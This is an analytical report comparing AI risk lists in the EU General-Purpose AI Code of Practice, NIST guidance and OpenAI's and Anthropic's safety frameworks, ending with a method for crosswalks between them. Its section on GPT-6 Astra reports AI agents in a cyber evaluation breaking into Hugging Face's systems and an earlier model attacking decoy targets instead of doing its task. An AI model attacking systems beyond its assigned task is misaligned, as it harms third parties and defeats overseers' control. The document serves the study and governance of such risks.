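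NIST has since worked on testing outside the profile. In July, Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) reported on a service that will grade models' performance in selected areas. In August, NIST released a draft of the TEVV-Athlon Framework (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation), according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). The framework is a four-stage method for organisations to build evaluations around their own objectives, as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests. This should produce tests that suit each organisation better, but a regulator may find it hard to compare companies' results.

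## Reading the systemic risk list in the EU Code of Practice

The EU Code of Practice has a much shorter list than NIST's, but companies that sign it must do more about each risk. For each model that the EU AI Act classes as carrying systemic risk, the provider (the company that puts the general-purpose model on the market) must assess the four specified risks, look for others, decide whether each is acceptable, and report its reasons to the AI Office. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has enforced the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

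The list is in Appendix 1 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter, published on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 13 independent experts wrote the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders.

### What Appendix 1 contains

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, start from the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which is a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale through the companies that build on the model. The appendix has four parts:

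- Types of risk (1.1). There are five, namely risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The drafters add examples, including major accidents, damage to public mental health, discrimination, environmental damage and concentration of power.
- Nature (1.2). Three essential characteristics repeat the legal definition. Six contributing ones describe risks that grow with a model's capabilities, grow with its reach, materialise quickly, set off other risks, are hard to reverse, or let a few people cause disproportionate damage.
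- Sources (1.3). The drafters list 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 affordances and other factors. An affordance is something that a model's configuration or setting makes possible, such as access to a company's email.
- Specified systemic risks (1.4). These are the four that every signatory has to assess.

Samwald and colleagues separate capabilities from propensities, a distinction the MIT team made only after coding hundreds of entries. They also separate both from the risks. For example, they list "discriminatory bias" as a propensity, and give harm to people's right to non-discrimination as an example of a risk. An assessor therefore doesn't have to deal with the mixture of mechanisms and outcomes that Galdon Clavell and colleagues complained about.

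The table gives the four specified risks with the core of each official definition. The last column is not part of the Code.

| Specified risk | Core of the definition | Main kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | "enabling chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents" | Capability |
| Loss of control | "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | Capability and propensity |
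| Cyber offence | "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" | Capability |
| Harmful manipulation | "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | Capability |

The CBRN and cyber entries both cover "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors. Testers can assess this with a human uplift study, one of the methods the Code lists, in which some people attempt a task with the model and others attempt it without. But the Code gives no value for "significantly" and no baseline. A model might cut a novice's work from six months to four compared with a search engine, but save no time compared with a rival model already on sale.

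Two entries can also cover the same event. If an attacker used a model to break into a chemical plant's control system and release chlorine, the attack would fit both the CBRN entry and the cyber offence entry, which includes attacks on critical infrastructure. This overlap matters less than those in NIST's list, because a provider must assess all four risks in full and gains nothing by choosing one heading over another.

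### How a provider identifies its risks

The procedure is in Measure 2.1 of the chapter, and it has two routes. The four specified risks go straight onto the provider's list. For everything else the provider works through three steps:

1. Compile a list of risks that could stem from the model and be systemic, starting from the five types. The provider "will draw upon" the examples in Appendix 1.1. It must also take into account general research, incidents and near misses involving its own or similar models, and anything relevant that the AI Office has told it.
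2. Analyse the nature and sources of each candidate, using Appendices 1.2 and 1.3.
3. Decide, from that analysis, which candidates are systemic risks stemming from the model.

Looking for other risks is therefore compulsory, but the provider decides whether it has found any.

Large-scale discrimination is a good test of the procedure because it is an obvious candidate but the outcome is unclear. Suppose several thousand European employers screen job applications with tools built on one company's model. Discrimination easily gets onto the list at step 1 because the drafters give it as an example. Published research on biased hiring software and complaints from applicants would also support including it.

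At step 2, two of the three essential characteristics are easy to show. Hiring decisions at thousands of firms affect the EU market, and every tool built on the model could inherit the same bias. It is harder to show that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. A provider that wanted to leave discrimination out would argue that a small, cheap model can rank applicants just as unfairly, so the risk is not specific to advanced models. The opposite argument is that the risk reaches this scale because of advanced capabilities, since employers hand over a whole shortlist unchecked only because the most advanced models can read an entire career history and give a plausible judgement.

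The second argument looks stronger, though a careful lawyer could defend either answer. Samwald and colleagues list "capabilities that could cause the persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" among the sources of systemic risk, which would be odd if such harms could never qualify. They also tell signatories, when in doubt, to interpret the appendix in light of how probable and severe the harm is.

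The risk has some of the six contributing characteristics but not others. It clearly grows with reach, and it is hard to reverse because people who never got an interview rarely find out why, but no small group of attackers sets it off. The drafters don't say how many of the six a risk needs. The sources are easier to identify: discriminatory bias, the number of business users, a low level of human oversight, and a lack of explainability.

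The provider decides at step 3 whether to include discrimination. If it leaves discrimination out, Measure 2.1 requires no further assessment of it. The provider must describe in its report to the AI Office how it identified risks of the five types, and must keep a record of key decisions in case the Office asks for it. Neither duty expressly requires a reason for each rejected risk, so a risk dropped at step 3 may have no entry in the provider's compliance file.

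The duty to report serious incidents could also bring the risk back. Signatories must report these incidents whether or not the harm was on their list, and the deadline for infringements of EU law that protects fundamental rights is 15 days. They must then use information from those reports the next time they carry out step 1. The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, including recruitment software, but Xinhua reports that the EU has postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems until December 2027.

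### From an identified risk to a Model Report

If the provider instead keeps discrimination on its list, it has almost the same work to do as for the four specified risks.

The first step is to write scenarios that describe how the risk might materialise. For example, the screening tools at 3,000 employers might rank applicants with Arabic names below equally qualified applicants with French ones. The Code calls for an "appropriate" number of scenarios at an appropriate level of detail.

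The provider then analyses the risk by gathering research that is not tied to its model, running evaluations, modelling the pathways to harm, and estimating the probability and severity of the harm. The evaluations must be at least state of the art, and some of the testing must be open-ended to find unexpected behaviour. For the hiring scenario, the provider could write 10,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and have the model pick one from each pair. Suppose it picks the French name 5,400 times. A model with no preference would pick it between about 4,900 and 5,100 times in 95% of such tests, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

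The Code gives the provider a lot of freedom over the form of the risk estimate, which can be a probability range with an amount of damage in euros or a single word, such as "moderate".

The provider must next decide whether each risk is acceptable, and the rules for the fifth risk, bias, differ from those for the four specified risks. For each of the four, the provider must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not reached. For example, a biological risk tier might be that the model can guide a novice through making a known pathogen. Bias does not fit such tiers well, because a more capable model is not necessarily more biased. For risks outside the four, the provider may use "other appropriate" criteria if tiers are unsuitable, but the Code applies the word "measurable" only to tiers.

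A provider could therefore adopt the criterion that its model shows no serious bias, and an assessor would struggle to say whether the 5,400 result met it. A stricter provider might rule that neither name may win more than 52% of pairs, then lower the limit to 51% to add the safety margin the Code requires for every risk. Its model, at 54%, would fail. A third provider could set its limit at 56%, subtract the same margin, and pass with the same 54% result.

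The two hospitals with different confabulation limits had the same problem, but it is less severe here because the provider has to write down its criterion, justify it and send it to the AI Office. The Office can then see that one company tolerates 52% and another 56%.

The criterion goes into the provider's Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how it manages systemic risk. The provider must approve the Framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, but it may have finished testing by then. It can also update the Framework, as long as it logs the change and the reason. These rules therefore don't guarantee the fourth of the five conditions for a usable list, that the provider fixes the limit before seeing the results.

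The AI Office has started to restrict the criteria themselves. Some providers want to count only marginal risk, the risk their model adds to what other models already make possible. The Office discussed this in July 2026 with the Signatory Taskforce, a group of the Code's signatories that it chairs. According to the German article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, it will accept marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict requirements for evidence and procedure. This partly settles the question of the baseline, since a company can't ordinarily excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's.

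If a risk is not acceptable, the provider must take measures such as withholding the model, restricting it or adding safeguards, and then repeat the assessment.

All of this ends up in the Model Report, which the AI Office must normally receive by the time the model goes on sale. The report must include:

- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold;
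- the results of every relevant evaluation, how the provider ran and scored it, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs;
- a comparison of each risk with the safeguards in place and with the model's full abilities drawn out;
- any available reports from independent outside evaluators.

The random samples are a good idea because someone at the AI Office could notice from five examples that the provider ran the CV test badly, for instance by using names that no real applicant has. For its most capable models, the provider must normally update the report at least every six months.

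Evidence about one model can also count towards another, separately for each risk. Under Appendix 2, a new model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" only if it scores no higher than an older reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and presents no materially different risk scenario. The provider then has lighter duties on matters such as outside access and publication. A model could qualify for cyber offence but not for manipulation, so the provider needs to file its evidence by risk, which makes the four entries work somewhat like rows in a compliance checklist.

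### From the drafts to the final text

The Code had a risk taxonomy from its first draft. The comment form for that draft, *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024), has a section called "Taxonomy of systemic risks". The final text makes four risks compulsory, and discrimination is not one of them.

The AI Act gives some support to the view that discrimination should be one of the compulsory risks too. Recital 110, part of the Act's introductory text, lists risks that international approaches have identified as needing attention. Harmful bias and discrimination are on that list, along with CBRN and cyber risks. But recitals guide interpretation and do not create duties, and this one does not require a code to treat every risk the same way.

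The Commission may also see fundamental rights as more than optional. According to Xinhua's summary of the Commission's July 2026 announcement, providers of the most advanced models must address cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights. This wording could reflect the Commission's emphasis or just Xinhua's paraphrase.

The drafters also left out key performance indicators, which are agreed measures of how well a signatory is doing. An assessor would have wanted them, and they would have been a natural place to set common limits. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 commitments for providers of models with systemic risk but no indicators. Its drafters had "sharpened" the reporting commitments instead, and they told stakeholders not to expect indicators in the final version. The final chapter has ten commitments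 and no indicators. According to CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, the Commission noted the omission in its opinion on the Code and found the reporting commitments adequate for now.

### A longer list from the academic literature

While the Code was being drafted, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) published *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, which lists 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 sources of it. They used the AI Act's definition of systemic risk and offered the list as a contribution to the EU's work. Co-author Peter Slattery also led the MIT AI Risk Repository, so the two lists are not fully independent.

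Uuk and colleagues searched three academic databases for phrases such as "systemic risk", "existential risk" and "societal harm". They found 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three researchers independently screened every title and abstract, checked 112 documents closely and kept 86. The categories come from a rapid review of which risks those documents discuss, with fuller coding left for a later version. Uuk and colleagues do not judge whether any of the risks is plausible.

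The table sorts their 13 categories by where the nearest equivalent appears in Appendix 1 of the Code. The matching is approximate.

| Place in Appendix 1 | Categories from Uuk and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Specified risks, at least in part | Control, information, security, warfare |
| Types or examples that a provider considers | Democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, harms to non-humans, power |
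| A contributing characteristic only | Irreversible change |
| No equivalent | Governance |

The Code leaves out very little of what the academic literature discusses. The main difference is that seven of the 13 categories depend on each provider's judgement.

There is a reasonable case for separating the lists this way, because some risks are easier for a company to test for than others. A company can test whether its model helps a novice grow a virus, but no in-house test can show whether the model will concentrate economic power in a few firms. Testability does not explain the treatment of discrimination, though, because the CV test takes little effort to run and is probably easier to interpret than any existing test for loss of control. The better explanation is the legal one, that discrimination is not clearly specific to the most advanced models.

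Uuk and colleagues argue that systemic risks usually build up gradually, like climate change, and seldom have a single source. Two of the Code's six contributing characteristics, speed and the power of a few people to cause great damage, fit an attack much better than a slow change, so a provider that scored candidate risks on all six would tend to rank attacks higher. Reach and irreversibility favour gradual risks, but the drafters don't weight the characteristics, so a provider can decide which count most.

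### Reviews and amendments

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the AI Office must review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by about the summer of 2027. CADE reports, citing the Commission's opinion, that new technology, emerging risks or enforcement experience could prompt an earlier change. The Office would share any new text with the signatories and invite them to sign it. A signatory can withdraw at any time.

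There is no sign that the list had been amended by early December 2026. The European Commission's main page about the Code mentions no amendment, and the Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in late October, describes the measures on responsibility in the same terms as the July 2025 chapter.

The AI Office has so far developed the Code by interpreting it. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the July 2026 meeting also covered how information about the real-world use of models could be used in systemic risk assessments. This could change how providers treat a risk like discrimination in hiring, even if the list stays the same, because a provider that studied how employers use its model would find it harder to claim that the risk does not exist.

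## Reading the risk lists in developers' safety frameworks

The EU Code leaves each provider to write its own framework and define its own risk tiers. Some companies had started writing frameworks long before the Code existed. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, the first document of its kind from any company according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI. OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) three months later.

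METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, describes in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* what developers' safety policies share, including conditions for halting development and plans for thorough testing. It also notes that each policy is unique. OpenAI's and Anthropic's risk lists both focus on catastrophes but differ a good deal.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic track

OpenAI has two frameworks. Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the beta on 15 April 2025 and sets out the company's own approach to the most serious risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* followed on 28 May 2026 and explains how OpenAI meets legal requirements, including the EU Code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundational one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026,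 its fifth version in less than five months.

| Risk | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds | Three tiers | Two thresholds |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Named, no threshold | Named, no tiers of their own | No threshold |
| Cyberattacks | Two thresholds | Three tiers | No threshold |
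| AI research and self-improvement | Two thresholds | Part of the loss-of-control tiers | One threshold |
| Autonomy and misalignment | Named, no threshold | Three tiers, mostly "exploratory" | One threshold |
| Manipulation | Removed in 2025 | Named, no tiers | No threshold |

The Preparedness Framework has three Tracked Categories, which have thresholds, and five Research Categories, which do not. The Research Categories are nuclear and radiological weapons, long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a safety test), autonomous replication, and undermining safeguards. OpenAI's definitions of sandbagging and undermining safeguards cover both ability and propensity, while the Tracked Categories are all capabilities.

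The frameworks differ most on cyberattacks. OpenAI delayed a model in 2026 because of its hacking ability, but an assessor using Anthropic's thresholds would have no category for the same test results.

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI is also unusual because it depends on how people use a system. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for acting on their own and for subterfuge. The same model could be below the threshold when it answers questions about recipes and above it when it helps to train its successor inside an AI company. An assessor would therefore need to know what the company lets the model do, as well as how the model performs in tests.

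### How a threshold works

Both companies build their lists from capability thresholds. A capability threshold describes something a model can do that requires certain safeguards, the developers' word for controls. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, whose writer worked with METR on the original idea in 2023, explains that a company would declare it unsafe to train a model with certain capabilities until the company had certain protections. This was supposed to make companies build the protections urgently.

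OpenAI uses two levels. A model at the High level significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level opens a new kind of route to severe harm, and it also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

The evacuation rule for airliners has both a threshold (44 seats) and an acceptance criterion (90 seconds). OpenAI's High and Critical levels are thresholds, like the 44 seats. Its acceptance criterion is that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but OpenAI gives no figure for this.

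The procedure has four steps:

1. Before release, OpenAI runs automated tests on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, with the best tools available. Each test has a score, chosen in advance, that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do.
2. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI leaders. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper work such as laboratory studies.
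3. For a model that has crossed, OpenAI writes a Safeguards Report. This pairs each way the harm could happen with the safeguards against it and the evidence that they work.
4. The group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

The Safeguards Report looks quite like a compliance checklist, since each route to harm has its own controls and evidence. The scores in step 1 also nearly meet the fourth condition for a usable list, that somebody fixes the acceptance criterion before the results arrive. But the scores are only indicative, and the group bases its decision on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

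### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical cyber threshold

In 2026 OpenAI applied its highest level for the first time, to a model called GPT-6 Astra. A model reaches Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- With tools, it can find zero-days (security flaws that nobody knew about) and write working exploits for them. These must be "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention".
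- It can devise and carry out new attack strategies from start to finish against well-defended targets, given only a high-level goal.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says it first determined on 7 August that Astra might have reached the Critical level. After preliminary tests, it announced that it could not rule this out.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recent, serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. On this version, Astra managed to run its own code far more often than OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far fewer tokens (the chunks of text that models produce). During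 the test, it also found two zero-days (previously unknown flaws) and used them in an attack.

Experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra built an attack that broke out of the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

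The evidence is strong that the exploits worked and that the targets were "hardened". It is weaker for "many" and "all severity levels", because the published examples come from browser software and one operating system, and OpenAI has never defined how many systems count as "many". It is also unclear from the announcement which of the two conditions Astra met, although the summary is closer to the first.

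A company in a hurry could have cited the word "many" to keep Astra at High. OpenAI read the wording more strictly, rated the model Critical and delayed parts of its development and release. Calling a model Critical also advertises it, but the delay was a real sacrifice, which makes OpenAI's judgement more believable. Still, another company could apply the same wording to the same results and honestly reach the opposite verdict.

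OpenAI then had to decide whether its safeguards were good enough. In a test of attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also tested the models' propensity to attack surrounding systems instead of doing their task. It built decoy targets for this test because, in July, AI agents taking one of its cyber evaluations had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

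These are big improvements, and OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient for release. About one request in 12 got past Astra's own refusals, though other layers, such as automated classifiers that look for misuse, may stop many of those. An outside assessor has no limit to compare this rate with, as with the hospital's 4.5% of invented references.

Version 2 of the framework also contains no standard for Critical safeguards, although OpenAI's rule for each Critical threshold is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet such a standard. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached a Critical threshold. On 18 August 2026, two weeks before it designated Astra as Critical, it was still promising that update.

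In the meantime, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, while smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls. These steps were costly and probably sensible, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether they satisfied the rule.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with a *Safety overview* (2026) that repeats the verdict. The full account is on a deployment safety website, where OpenAI (2026) records later changes, such as a September appendix on always-on agents built with Astra.

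Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of the Preparedness Framework dates from 2023. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November the company had introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and a safety review at each stage from research to release.

### The same danger at different levels

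OpenAI and Anthropic each have a lower and a higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but differences in wording mean the two pairs don't match.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold: who gets the help | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree |
| Lower threshold: what they can do | Create known biological or chemical threats | Create or obtain, and also deploy, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
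| Higher threshold: who gets the help | An expert, or nobody, if the model works alone with tools | A well-funded team that lacks a world-leading specialist |
| Higher threshold: what they can do | Develop a new threat on a par with the most dangerous known agents, or fully produce a regulated or new biological one | Design and deploy a new weapon that could cause an event like COVID-19 or worse |
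| Response at the higher threshold | Halt development until the company has specified Critical safeguards | Apply at least the existing protections to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on the likeliest threats |

The lower thresholds are fairly close, but a model that helps a novice make a known toxic chemical without helping them spread it appears to cross OpenAI's and might not cross Anthropic's. The baselines also differ. OpenAI compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic gives no date for its lower threshold, and for the higher one it suggests comparing with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

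The higher thresholds differ more. Suppose a model connected to laboratory equipment could produce a known, regulated pathogen from start to finish with no human involved. OpenAI would have to class the model as Critical and halt development. Under Anthropic's policy the pathogen would not count as a novel weapon, so the model would fall under the lower threshold, where the main response is to maintain or improve the company's existing filters, access controls and security.

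The two companies also measure the acceleration of AI research differently. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement applies if AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold applies if progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a major cause.

Anthropic's example of the doubling assumes that a normal year brings 3 times as much computing power and algorithms that are 3 times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the speed fits two years of progress into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. On the same assumptions, OpenAI's fivefold speed would bring a gain of 9⁵, or about 59,000 times, if it lasted a full year.

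A company whose progress had tripled could therefore be past Anthropic's threshold but far short of OpenAI's. Each threshold can also be met in a second way, which could change the result. A superhuman AI research scientist would meet OpenAI's, and models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost would meet Anthropic's.

OpenAI even defines "severe harm" differently in two of its documents. In the Preparedness Framework, it means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In the Frontier Governance Framework, it includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

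Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats, without setting a numerical threshold. It covers the legal definitions in separate documents. An assessor who finds "no severe risk" in a company's file should therefore ask which definition the company used.

### How a risk gets onto the list

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria, which it based partly on Meta's Frontier AI Framework:

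- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal route from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: testers can run evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could reach the thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in the framework's definition.
- Net new: nobody could cause the harm in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost, with the tools of 2021.
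- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or nobody could feasibly put it right.

Anthropic's policy has no comparable test. The company writes that it wants to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. It must explain in its regular Risk Reports how it chose which threats to assess.

Biased hiring, the example from the EU Code, shows what these criteria exclude. Employers who screen applicants with a biased model cause harm by a plausible route, and the test with 10,000 pairs of CVs measures it well. But the harm doesn't kill anyone, and the losses are very unlikely to reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Employers also discriminated long before AI, so the risk probably isn't net new either. A chatbot that leaks one woman's home address fails the severity test more clearly.

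Both companies say they deal with lesser harms elsewhere. Anthropic points to its Usage Policy and its research on social effects, and OpenAI to safeguards and research outside the framework, including work on preventing bias in its products. This is a good reason to leave bias and privacy off a list of catastrophes, but a company could then have all the evidence its own framework requires and none about either.

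More oddly, the measurability criterion means that a risk can lose its threshold partly because the company has no good way to test for it. OpenAI's analysis suggests that nuclear risks are likely to be substantially more severe than radiological ones, yet version 2 of the framework moved both from the tracked list to the Research Categories. OpenAI's reasons are understandable. One is that physical barriers such as access to fissile material make a nuclear weapon very hard to build. Another is that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so OpenAI cannot fully study the problem by itself.

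In Version 2, OpenAI also dropped the Low and Medium levels because they had played no practical role. It split the old Model Autonomy category into AI self-improvement, which it tracks, and two Research Categories. It also removed persuasion, and *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported this as the end of treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

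OpenAI explained that many of the problems need solutions at the level of society, and that persuasion did not fit its criteria. It would rely instead on a ban on using its products to manipulate political views, and on investigating influence operations. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that society has to respond, but thought that OpenAI was still responsible. He quoted the beta's Critical threshold for persuasion, which described content strong enough "to convince almost anyone to take action" on a belief that goes against their own interest. If a model could do that, the result would presumably be severe.

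OpenAI added manipulation back to its risk list in 2026 because the EU Code requires providers to assess it. The Frontier Governance Framework has a section on manipulation but no tiers, and OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". OpenAI argues that monitoring after release would work better than testing beforehand, which may be true of influence operations because they show up as patterns across many accounts. But the Code calls for measurable tiers for each of its four specified risks. The framework is only the public summary of what OpenAI keeps for the EU, so the full version may include them.

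### When the author of the list is also the judge

OpenAI and Anthropic can each rewrite their own safety framework and approve their own models under it, whereas an aircraft manufacturer can neither rewrite the evacuation rule nor approve its own aeroplane. The most serious criticism of the frameworks starts from this difference.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks below acceptable levels. Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) announced in February 2026, split the list of measures into those the company plans to take itself and those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations unilaterally. Most of the stricter standards are recommendations, including that a developer make a strong argument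 that it has contained each risk.

Anthropic's reason is that risk depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic does promise to delay development as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. GovAI accepted part of this reasoning. It preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company would not follow, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

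OpenAI's exception is narrower. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own, as long as this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Both companies allow arguments about marginal risk, which the EU's AI Office says it will accept only in exceptional circumstances.

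The judging is mostly internal as well. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The company must get a full outside review only if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version omits important information. Anthropic decides whether each condition is met, and "highly capable" refers only to the threshold for automated AI research. A model that had crossed the threshold for novel biological weapons, but not the one for research, would not trigger a compulsory review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, could still ask for one.

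GovAI values the Risk Reports for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet give much detail in advance about which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch found version 2 of the framework clearly better than the beta, but objected that the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment".

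Anthropic shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, who can report concerns anonymously, and plans to commission a yearly outside check on whether it followed its own procedures. Outside reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and must be approved by its Long-Term Benefit Trust. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, says that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, all outside organisations, will assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring on site. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

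The outside assessors should make it harder for OpenAI to misreport a result like Astra's 91.5%. They would help more if they also had a limit to compare it with. Anthropic thinks third parties should ultimately decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are good enough.

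## Matching the entries of one list to those of another

A company that signs the EU Code, follows NIST's guidance and keeps its own safety framework has three lists of risks to work through. It would rather run each test once and use the result for all three, but it can do so only where their entries correspond. A crosswalk is a table in which each row pairs an entry from one list with a corresponding entry from another.

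Many crosswalks are hard to use. In NIST's guide to making them for cybersecurity and privacy documents, *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) point out that many record only that two items are related. A reader has to go back to both documents to find out whether the items are equivalent, whether they overlap, or whether one is a prerequisite for the other.

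### How to make a crosswalk

Most of this procedure comes from Scarfone and colleagues. The advice on versions follows the practice of Galdon Clavell and colleagues.

1. Write down who will use the crosswalk and why. A developer might need to know which of its existing tests also count under the EU Code.
2. Choose the direction. A crosswalk that starts from the Eticas taxonomy never mentions copyright, because Eticas has no entry for it. Galdon Clavell and colleagues found this gap by starting from NIST's 12 risks and looking for each one in their own list. A developer should likewise start from the list that its regulator uses.
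3. Choose the level of detail. If a document has 10 broad headings, 100 sections and 1,000 detailed items, matching all 1,000 may take more time than anyone has. Matching only the 10 would be quick but much less useful.
4. Compare the definitions, not the names. Two of NIST's own frameworks have a nearly identical sentence about managing identities, except that one has "users" where the other has "individuals". Whether the sentences mean the same thing depends on how each framework uses those words.
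5. Assign a type of match.
6. Record the reason for the match, the date and the version of both lists.
7. Do all this for a sample first, and have another expert review it before matching the rest.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues take their match types from SKOS, a web standard for linking lists of terms. The table's last column is not part of the standard.

| Match type | Meaning | Use of the same evidence |
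|---|---|---|
| Exact | The two entries mean the same thing | Should count for both |
| Close | The entries are similar enough to swap for some purposes | Probably counts for both, after a check |
| Broader | The other entry covers all of this one and more | Covers only part of the other entry |
| Narrower | The other entry covers only part of this one | Counts only if it includes that part |
| Related | The entries are connected, but none of the other types fits | Needs a fresh assessment |

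Scarfone and colleagues offer a similar set of types and add "no relationship", which is worth recording because it shows that somebody looked.

### An easy case: leaks of personal data

Nearly every list has something about personal data. Galdon Clavell and colleagues matched their entry on leaks of personally identifiable information (PII) to seven outside frameworks:

| Framework | What it is | Matching item | Match type |
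|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | Certification standard for AI agents | Control A.6, "Prevent PII leakage" | Exact |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Database of published risks | Subdomain on privacy leaks | Exact |
| AIR 2024 | 314 risk types from regulations and company policies | Clause on PII | Exact |
| IBM AI Risk Atlas | IBM's own taxonomy | "Revealing personal information in output" | Exact |
| NIST AI 600-1 | Voluntary guidance | Data privacy | Close |
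| Data Privacy Vocabulary | Shared terms for data protection | Unauthorised data disclosure | Close |
| EU AI Act | Law | Article 15(5), on confidentiality attacks | Narrower |

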